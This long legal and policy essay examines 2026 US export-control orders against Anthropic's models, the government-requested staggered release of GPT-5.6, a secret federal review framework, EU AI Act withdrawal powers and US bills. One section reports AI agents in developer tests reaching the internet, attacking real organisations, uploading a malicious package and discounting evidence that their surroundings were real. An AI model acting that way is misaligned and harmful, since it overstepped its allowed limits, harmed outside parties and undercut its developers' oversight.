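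Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so it is hard to see how the interim power applied unless the government had already identified models of this kind. Kessler's answer that these letters need no interagency review may be right for the military-intelligence regulation, but it is weak under § 4817, which requires agencies to work together before anything can be controlled. Even a valid interim control would cover only exports and transfers, so the government would still have to show that using a model counts as one or the other.

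### An engineer in Texas asks a question

Suppose a Brazilian engineer working in Austin on a temporary visa asks Fable 5 why her employer's billing program keeps crashing, and reads the answer. She is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident, so export rules treat her as a foreign person. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines a deemed export as the transfer of technology or source code, expressly excluding object code, to a foreign person in the United States. To treat her use of Fable 5 as a deemed export, the government therefore has to show that the model is technology or source code and that she received it.

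The statute defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of another item. The regulations say "required" instead of "necessary". A drawing of a turbine blade is technology because somebody needs it to make the turbine. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick's letter did not identify any item that Fable 5 is needed to develop, produce or use. The regulatory definition includes the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and presumably refers to engineering models.

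Officials could instead call Fable 5 software, but giving a foreigner object code inside the United States is not a deemed export. Object code is the version of a program that a computer executes, and people can barely decipher it, unlike the source code that programmers write and read. A model's weights are numbers for a machine to compute with, so they look much more like object code than source code.

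Even if the model is technology, the engineer has to receive it for her use to count as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* lists two ways this can happen. Her inspection of an item can reveal technology or source code, or somebody can pass it to her in speech or writing. She has inspected only an answer about a billing program, and hasn't seen the model's weights, architecture or code.

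The bureau wrote this definition in 2016, in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, and its explanation at the time is awkward for Lutnick. In a passage that Harvard Law Review quotes, the bureau said that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release. Theoretical or potential access is not a release either, according to *Get Ready Here They Come*, an article on the law firm Wiley's website. If a foreign visitor glances at a machine in a factory, that is a release only if the glance shows her how the machine works. The engineer in Austin sees even less, because she sees only the model's output.

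The bureau had treated cloud software the same way for years. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on these opinions ever since, and Mayer Brown notes that they are still on the bureau's website. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, nobody may rely on an advisory opinion as a determination that an item is subject to the regulations. This limit doesn't help the government much, because it concerns which items the rules cover, not what counts as exporting them.

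Congress seems to have shared the bureau's old view. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate remote access to controlled technology. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that the bureau lacked this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt.

One Commerce rule narrows the object-code exclusion. It applies to "access information", such as a password that unlocks protected software. Under a clarification published in the Federal Register (2023), releasing software by handing over such information includes releasing object code. A government lawyer might argue that the rule covers an API key because it resembles a password, but the engineer's key only lets her send questions to Fable 5, and she can't use it to open or copy the model. The clarification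 would matter far more to someone who gave away the login to the server where the weights are stored.

If the engineer moves to Toronto, the deemed-export rule no longer applies, and neither does its exclusion of object code. The government would then have to show an actual shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. This is slightly easier to argue, because an answer crosses the border each time she uses Fable 5. But the letter required a licence for the model, not for its answers.

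### The employee who can open the weights

The case for export controls is stronger for a Brazilian researcher at Anthropic's San Francisco offices whose job lets her open and copy the files that hold the weights. With enough computing power, she could run the model without Anthropic. Rozenshtein calls the weights "the cleanest fit" for export controls. Harvard Law Review doubts the rest of the government's case but agrees that access to the weights is probably a release of technology.

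For a time, model weights had their own entry on the control list, 4E091. The Biden administration created it in January 2025 as part of its AI Diffusion Rule, but the Trump administration declined to enforce the rule. The lack of a working entry probably didn't invalidate Lutnick's letter, because the military-intelligence regulation covers any item subject to the Export Administration Regulations, including unlisted items, which fall into a catch-all category called EAR99.

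The government could probably have required licences for foreign employees who handle the weights. An order limited to them would not have addressed officials' concern about jailbreaks, because every customer would have kept access. Rozenshtein also warns that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards and, over time, cause American AI companies to lose the foreign staff they depend on. Lutnick's letter covered every foreign employee, including those who only type questions into Claude, as customers do. For them, the legal argument is as weak as it is for the engineer in Austin.

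### Whether a product on sale to everyone is "published"

Anthropic could also have argued that Fable 5 was "published". Under § 734.7, technology or software is "published", and therefore outside the regulations, once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". One example is a subscription open to anyone who wants to buy the information. Harvard Law Review considers this a plausible exception for Anthropic, and Fable 5 was on sale to the public.

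The exception is weaker than it looks because Anthropic kept the model itself secret, although subscribers could buy its answers. Anthropic also refuses customers in some countries, which is hard to reconcile with "without restriction". Mythos 5 went only to selected partners, so it would not qualify under any reading of the exception.

The exception also perversely favors developers that give up control of their weights. Once a developer posts its weights for anybody to download, they count as published and the regulations no longer apply, though nobody can ever get the copies back. Meanwhile, a developer that keeps its weights private and can cut off any user within hours remains exposed to a letter like Lutnick's. Even the Biden-era entry for weights did not cover open models. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, calls this ironic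 and explains that nobody can practically contain a model after publication. The bureau has limited the exception before. It still controls the export of computer files for making certain gun parts on automated machines, even when the files are freely available on the internet. It could presumably write a similar rule for weights, but it would have to do so before the developer posted them.

### The government's best replies

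The Commerce Department has not defended its reading in court. Lawyers have worked out arguments it could make, and some are stronger than the letter's wording suggests.

One argument for treating access as an export is based on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek copy its models' abilities this way. On this view, access amounts to a slow release of the model, because a developer who collects enough answers can copy its abilities. Harvard Law Review replies with a comparison to object code. The regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though an expert can, with great effort, work back from it to something like the source code. By that reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make an answer a controlled release.

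The comparison isn't perfect, since distillation may be the more practical of the two for a well-funded competitor. But distillation requires an enormous number of answers, and the engineer in Austin asked for one. The risk of distillation would be a good reason to limit how much any customer can extract, or to cut off companies suspected of doing it, but it is a poor reason to treat every question from a foreigner as an export.

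Rozenshtein suggests a cleverer argument, based on the model's answers instead of the model itself. If the regulations control software for conducting cyberattacks, information needed to develop or use that software counts as technology. Suppose the engineer asks for working code to break into a power company's network, and Fable 5 supplies it. She now has the information in writing, so it has clearly been released to her, and the government has a real argument that an export took place, wherever the weights were.

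This argument covers only some answers. An explanation of why a billing program crashes isn't technology for a cyberattack, and information about a flaw that is already public would fall under the exception for published material. Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick's letter named the models but did not mention outputs or the controlled items they might help produce. Answers nobody has requested yet also look like the "potential access" that the bureau set aside in 2016.

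Rozenshtein writes that to ban all foreign use because some answers are dangerous, the government would have to justify the ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's safeguards were not good enough to stop those answers. Anthropic and the administration disagreed about whether the safeguards were good enough. The precautionary argument is stronger for Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, than for Fable 5.

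Government lawyers could also argue that the statute is broader than the bureau's own definitions. The regulations partly support this argument, because the part that defines an export describes how far the bureau has used its legal authority rather than the full extent of that authority. But Lutnick used a letter under the existing regulations instead of writing a new definition, and such a letter can't reach further than those regulations do. A broader statute would therefore help the bureau write a new rule but wouldn't help it defend its June order.

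The Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services, but they rest on a different statute from Commerce's export controls, and Harvard Law Review doubts that Commerce can adopt the Treasury's reading. Using sanctions instead could also be difficult, because the sanctions statute forbids controls on "informational materials", a category that arguably includes a chatbot's answers.

The underlying difficulty, as Reddie writes, is that what crosses the border is "access to capability rather than possession of technology". Officials have good reason to worry about capability, since an attacker can use a model without owning it. But Congress and the bureau wrote the export rules around possession, so the government has a much stronger case against an employee who has the weights than against an engineer who only queries the model.

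### Congress asks, and a customer sues

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions, published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the process for identifying an emerging technology and, if not, on what basis it could skip that process. They requested the facts behind the supposed military-intelligence risk, the technical tests, and the criteria for lifting the order. They also asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities, and whether other developers would get similar letters.

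The four members asked for a reply by 26 June, also the day Lutnick partly reopened Mythos 5. Kessler's testimony in July covered only some of their concerns, mainly the interagency review and the technical tests. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Kessler expected the government to develop more rules on frontier releases, but said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

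Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company and Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington, DC. It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It had employees in Canada, so even a perfectly targeted order would have affected it.

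In *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export statute, and it also invoked the protection for informational materials. The case could have produced the first ruling on whether remote use of a model is an export. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can "shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning, without evidence, and without process".

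Lutnick lifted the controls without abandoning the position that foreigners' access to a hosted model can be a deemed export. His letter of 26 June, in the text Axios published, waived the licence requirement for approved organisations, "including deemed exports and reexports", and he used almost the same words when he withdrew the controls on both models four days later. Such a waiver makes sense only if the department still holds that position. Mayer Brown warns that the same reasoning could extend to other cloud products built on AI, especially security tools that find software flaws, although the department may have meant only to address the hacking abilities of these particular models.

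### The November rule on chips

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security did regulate remote access to chips. Chinese companies that can't buy advanced American chips can rent time on them in data centres abroad. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to export such chips when the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to supply a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The bureau set a numerical threshold for "significant", exempted commercial recommendation systems such as those of online shops, and invited comments for 60 days.

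For new shipments, this approach avoids the problem with the June letter, because shipping a chip is clearly an export and the bureau can attach a condition about remote use to it. For chips already abroad, the approach is closer to Lutnick's theory. A data centre that starts serving a Chinese company above the threshold also needs a licence, even though no chip moves, because the bureau treats the change of use as a transfer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes some of the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier data-centre arrangements as "contestable".

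The same rule formally removed the control-list entry for model weights, so the bureau now has a detailed public rule about renting the chips that run a model but no specific listing for the weights. Mayer Brown had suggested in June that the bureau could use a temporary category on the control list, known as 0Y521, to set technical thresholds for the models it is concerned about. Developers would then know in advance which models might need a licence, but the bureau would still have to explain why answering a user's question counts as exporting the model.

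## GPT-5.6: a release narrowed at the government's request

Two weeks after the Commerce Department used a doubtful reading of export law to take Fable 5 offline, officials asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of customers at first. OpenAI agreed, although the officials invoked no law. At the time, the government was still building the voluntary system for reviewing new models that President Trump had ordered on 2 June.

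### The executive order of 2 June

The order was a change of direction for Trump. On his first day in office he had scrapped a Biden-era requirement for AI companies to submit safety tests to the government (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). By May 2026 the Commerce Department was signing agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). But Trump called off a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because he did not want to "get in the way" of the American lead over China, PBS reported. The order he eventually signed cut the government's review period from a proposed 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

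The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), tells agencies to design a voluntary review for developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The developer can then let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

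As the order is worded, the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, though news reports usually describe it as a review before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence. The White House cites the order as proof that no developer needs permission to release a model, but another clause leaves every department's existing legal powers intact. Lutnick could therefore use export controls against Anthropic ten days after the order without contradicting its text. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer couldn't use it to sue over its review.

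A separate section set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA were to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm which are real and decide which repairs are most urgent. Without this, several teams with powerful models could presumably scan the same program and overwhelm its maintainers with duplicate reports. The administration launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, according to the law firm K&L Gates in *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

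### About 20 customers

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with officials since before the order against Anthropic, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also spoke on Wednesday 24 June to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

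The source said that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own results partly support that claim. On ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, was competitive with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners in April, and used only about a third as much output. But in OpenAI's tests on Firefox and on Chromium, the software behind Google's Chrome browser, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below its internal "Cyber Critical" safety threshold, though it admitted that such thresholds can't capture every way in which people might combine a model with other tools.

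The preview began on Friday 26 June. OpenAI gave access to roughly 20 customers but did not name any of them, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). They could use the models through OpenAI's API and its programming tool Codex, and Quartz (2026) also mentions Amazon's Bedrock. The limit applied to the two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, as well as to Sol. OpenAI rated Terra about level with its earlier model GPT-5.5, although all three new models did much better on a second hacking test when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

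The people involved gave different accounts of how customers were selected. Altman wrote in a memo to staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan that it shared names and the government gave feedback. The White House denied that anyone's approval was necessary. All three accounts could describe the same process, in which OpenAI proposes a customer, an official objects or doesn't, and OpenAI would be unlikely to admit a customer the official objected to.

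OpenAI said in its announcement that this kind of access process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer networks. The company accepted the limit because it saw this as the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had also examined Fable 5's safeguards, tested GPT-5.6 while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI announced a public launch late on Tuesday 7 July and began offering all three models across ChatGPT, Codex and the API on Thursday 9 July, as Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push*. The preview had lasted 13 days.

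It is hard to tell what the public gained from the delay. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials but did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). He described a "collaborative back and forth" and defended government testing, provided that the process is "understandable, fair and quick". It is also unclear how much of the delay the government caused. OpenAI had planned for outside testers to keep attacking the safeguards throughout the preview, and it might have wanted a phased release anyway.

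### How a request differs from an order

| | Order to Anthropic, 12 June | Request to OpenAI, late June |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A letter from the Commerce Secretary | Conversations with officials, with no public document |
| Penalty for refusing | Criminal and civil penalties | None stated |
| Written reasons | A risk of foreign military use, without evidence | None published |
| Notice | 90 minutes, according to a source at Anthropic | Talks that began at least two weeks before the launch |
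| Appeal | An application for a licence, or a lawsuit | No decision to appeal against |
| Effect on users | Customers lost a model they were using | The public had to wait for a new model |

The request was much milder for users than the other of the two restrictions. No company had built a product on GPT-5.6, so no product stopped working. As far as outsiders know, customers with access could use the model regardless of their employees' nationality. It is also better for officials to raise concerns about a model's hacking ability before launch than three days after it. Anthropic had already shown with Mythos Preview that a company can voluntarily start with selected partners.

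OpenAI may not have been free to refuse, even though the government stated no penalty. It had just seen the Commerce Department force a competitor's best models off the market. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* cites a source who said that Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. If that is accurate, "request" understates the pressure on OpenAI. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists federal contracts, research funding and classified work among the government's less visible means of pressure. In June the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that the order's review periods and trusted partners could become expectations that companies feel they must meet, and OpenAI was meeting such expectations before the agencies had finished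 writing them down.

The request also left much less of a record than Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, which lawyers, members of Congress and Legion LegalTech could all challenge. A company left out of the GPT-5.6 preview may not have known whether an official had rejected it or OpenAI had never put its name forward.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained that the administration was "deciding company by company who gets access to the newest AI model". In Roytburg and Nolan's article, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, similarly described an informal licensing regime "with no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power". Their worry is partly about favouritism. There is no public evidence that officials favoured anyone in choosing the 20 customers, but such evidence would be hard to find because the names are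 secret and there are no published criteria. The government's possible financial interest adds to the worry. Quartz (2026) reported that on the day of the public launch, Altman confirmed that talks about the government taking a stake in OpenAI were continuing.

### Who chooses the first users

On 17 July CNBC reported that the administration was now deciding which companies could use the newest models before everyone else. Its article, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relied on two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Until then, Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had chosen those of Daybreak, its own programme for cybersecurity partners. One of the sources said future releases to such partners would need explicit government approval. According to the article, Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge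 of that approval.

A White House official again denied that the government approves private companies' releases, telling CNBC that testing is voluntary and that companies decide when and how widely to release a model. That is hard to reconcile with the events of June, when Lutnick issued a list of institutions allowed to use Mythos 5 and OpenAI described its first customers as people the government had cleared.

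CNBC's account of Gold Eagle is less certain. The executive order gives the clearinghouse the job of finding and fixing software flaws, not deciding who gets a model. In the same section, Trump told the Department of Homeland Security, which helps run the clearinghouse, to make it easier for public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure to get covered frontier models where appropriate, but that is far from approving a developer's partners. At the launch, the White House said Gold Eagle was already receiving vulnerability reports and prioritizing patches, according to CyberScoop. The power to help choose early users comes from the order's other section, on frontier models, under which the government is supposed to "collaborate" with developers that volunteer. Officials may have decided to run both jobs through one office, or CNBC's source may have mixed them up.

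There is a decent case for giving the government some say. Intelligence agencies may know that an applicant has ties to a foreign military when the developer does not, and the suspicions about a South Korean member of Glasswing had already soured relations with Anthropic. Officials may also care more than a developer does about a rural hospital or a small water company, which will never be a large customer. These are good reasons for officials to object to particular names or suggest others, but weaker reasons for keeping the criteria secret, since an applicant can't correct a mistake it doesn't know about.

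### A review whose rules are secret

The White House said it finished the voluntary framework by its early August deadline. It went over the document with selected companies on 4 August and did not plan to release it to anyone else, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already seen a draft and sent joint comments. Campus Technology reported that the White House accepted their request to keep comparing versions of a model during development without government interference.

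Outsiders know the framework's contents only through people briefed on the White House meetings, who told Axios that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks but doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, which involves officials from several agencies, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. That makes sense for testing safeguards, but it leaves little time to fix a serious problem without delaying the release.

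The framework exempts open-weight models and states that it does not restrict them after release. This is a large gap in a system meant to control hacking ability. On the day of CNBC's report, the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that had largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. David Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic in June, wrote "This is how you lose the AI race" and warned against getting bogged down in rules that other countries won't follow. The exemption spares American developers of open models a burden that their Chinese competitors don't have, but, like the export rules' exception for published material, it favours models that nobody can recall over ones that a provider can switch off.

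Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed test of hacking ability could help attackers measure and improve their own tools. That doesn't explain why the definitions, the deadlines or the method of choosing partners should be secret. On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked how the government decides that a model is a national security risk, whether independent experts take part and how a developer can appeal. As a compromise, they suggested a public answer with a classified annex. They also argued that unpredictable restrictions could push customers towards Chinese models.

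The framework's secrecy gives small developers a further grievance. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and the right wants the White House to publish it, and notes that only big companies have read it. A start-up whose model suddenly becomes good at hacking would have to ask officials whether the rules apply to it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) described it in *The Many Open Questions* as a "de facto" licensing system.

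Under such a system, the public learns very little about government review from an ordinary launch. OpenAI made GPT-6.1 Terra available to paying ChatGPT subscribers and through the API on 26 October, according to *GPT-6.1 Terra in ChatGPT Work, Codex, and the API* (2026). The government might have reviewed the model for a month beforehand, or decided that a mid-range model didn't need a review. There seems to be no public account of what officials did about the stronger models that followed, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2, Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The government probably did some review of Fable 5.2, since Anthropic had promised on 30 June to give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier. If officials asked any of the three companies to delay a release or exclude a customer, neither side has had to disclose it.

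## Laws that let a regulator withdraw a model: the EU AI Act and US bills

In June 2026 US officials had no law designed for taking an AI model off the market, so they used export controls against Anthropic and made an informal request to OpenAI. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, roughly one that can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. A company that refuses risks a large fine. Three proposals in Congress would give US officials a comparable power.

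### From a request for documents to a ban

The Commission supervises these models through its AI Office. Under Article 91, it can request the documents a provider has to keep, or any other information it needs to check whether the provider is complying. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for misleading answers.

If the answers aren't enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting a board of member-state representatives. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers arising from the abilities of the most advanced models. An alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists can prompt such an evaluation.

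These evaluations can go much deeper than a customer's use of a chatbot. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets the Commission demand access to the weights, the machines that host the model and everything the provider's employees can reach. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that the company can't see what the testers try.

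A ban becomes possible under Article 93. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a provider:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal mainly with documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

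The Act attaches conditions to the two mildest measures but none specifically to the most drastic. Read literally, the Commission could ask a provider to withdraw a model it has never evaluated. But EU judges would probably expect the Commission to try a milder measure first, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate. The AI Office can also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting any measure. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter.

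Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), part of EU law on unsafe products. The Act's preamble, quoted on Mishcon's *Article 94* page, calls this "a safeguard". An authority has to state the exact grounds for its decision and explain how to challenge it. It also has to give the company at least 10 working days to respond beforehand, compared with the 90 minutes Anthropic's side says the company got in June. In an urgent case the authority can act first, but then it has to hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the decision.

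Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the provider intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, gives misleading information, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a measure requested under Article 93, such as withdrawing a model. At least on paper, then, a withdrawal request is not really optional, unlike the one OpenAI received. Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

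For a company with €50 billion in annual sales, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion. That is a strong incentive to comply, but if the company refuses to turn off a model that runs in Virginia, the Commission can't do so itself.

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects, and if it has made a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that the provider appears at first look to have broken the Act.

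A provider could reasonably argue that the Commission gave itself this power. The Act authorises it to write "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for fining companies, and a product ban goes well beyond that. The EU's laws on online platforms, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, explicitly let the Commission order interim measures, while the AI Act's chapter on supervising general-purpose models contains no such provision. Article 101 also doesn't list disobeying an interim order as grounds for a fine, though the Commission could still fine the provider for the underlying breach.

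### What it means to recall a model

Article 3 of the AI Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. An AI system is roughly a finished product, such as a chatbot, and a model is the part inside it that computes the answers. Withdrawal means any measure that aims to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means any measure that aims to get a system back from the organisations using it, take it out of service or disable it. Article 93 uses both terms for models without defining them again, so lawyers have to work out by analogy what they mean for a model.

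A withdrawal takes a product such as a toaster out of shops, while a recall reaches the ones already in people's kitchens. The difference is less clear for a hosted model. Suppose a company in Madrid sells a contract-review app built on one. A withdrawal would presumably stop the provider from accepting new European customers, and a recall would cut off the Madrid company's API key. But the Act defines "making available" as supplying a model for distribution or use, and the provider of a hosted model supplies it anew every day. A withdrawal might therefore cut off the Madrid company too, without a hearing, because the borrowed procedural rights belong to the model's provider.

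The provider could limit the recall of a hosted model to the EU market by blocking European accounts and connections, but a Madrid company with an American subsidiary might keep access through the subsidiary's account.

A provider that has published a model's weights can take down its own download page and ask people to delete their copies. This might satisfy the law even if the copies still work, because the definition of recall covers measures "aiming to" disable a system.

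### What changed on 2 August 2026

Providers have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025. Providers of the most advanced models must notify the Commission and assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, when its powers to request information, evaluate models, demand their withdrawal and impose fines took effect. The implementing regulation, with its interim measures, entered into force eight days later.

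According to the European Commission, the rules do not apply until 2 August 2027 for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. GPT-4o is presumably one of these, since OpenAI was already updating it in April 2025.

The AI Office doesn't seem eager to use its strongest powers. It holds technical discussions with providers about how they manage risk, which the European Commission calls "a first tool of choice", and uses its formal powers only when those discussions aren't enough. Most of the relevant providers have also signed a voluntary code of practice on meeting their duties.

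### The agents that left their test environments

The first known test of these powers concerns models that misbehaved during their developers' experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, and by 9 September it had disclosed four incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake gave them internet access.

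In October the Commission sent both companies requests for information. It asked for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations based in the EU, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month, though the decision might be delayed until January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

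Under the implementing regulation, the Commission opens formal proceedings to consider a fine. It can request a model's withdrawal under Article 93 of the AI Act whether or not it has opened proceedings, so a formal investigation would not be a direct step towards a ban.

The companies' best defence is that the Act may not cover research. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised this doubt in October, and the lawyers in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also contested the Act's reach. Article 2, as reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection consultancy, exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a developer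 is still using for research before release.

The second exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents did attack real systems, but this helps the Commission less than it seems to, because the Act defines real-world testing as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data about how a system performs. Anthropic meant to run a simulation, and the agents attacked real systems because of its mistake.

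The timing of the tests may matter more, because the exemption for work "prior to" release no longer fits a model that was already on sale in Europe when it was tested. In one of the incidents, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic identified that model as Mythos 5, which it had released to selected partners on 9 June. The Commission would need to establish when each test happened and whether any European customer had the model by then.

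The Commission could also rely on the duty to manage systemic risk. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, written at the safety organisation Apollo Research before these incidents, Pistillo (2025) points out that for models the Act covers, this duty applies "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. Bloomberg's sources seem to have meant something similar when they said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This is probably the Commission's best argument for any model that later went on sale, but it is hard to reconcile with an exemption for "any" testing before release. Pistillo offers a compromise in which the Act covers a model once its developer puts it to work inside the company, unless that work is purely scientific. Testing before that point would arguably not be covered.

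Even if the Commission wins that argument, binding commitments about how the companies isolate their tests would be a more fitting remedy for a badly configured test network than withdrawing the models. The case for acting against the models themselves is that Anthropic found they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and they might do the same when working as a customer's agent.

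### Three proposals in Congress

None of the American proposals was law in early December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of them. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July with four other members, after publishing a draft of a broader AI law. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with stricter rules for larger developers. The July version let an official, apparently the Commerce Secretary, suspend a model's development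 or deployment, according to Policy Gradients, a newsletter of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation. That version would also have overridden some new state laws on audits and incident reports, but Trahan's revised version would not. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so a decision to block a model would presumably depend on how dangerous the model is rather than on whether its developer broke a rule.

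Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, the mandatory licence that President Trump avoided in his executive order of 2 June. In September, Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress could not leave AI companies to regulate themselves, as it had done with social media companies. He also praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies.

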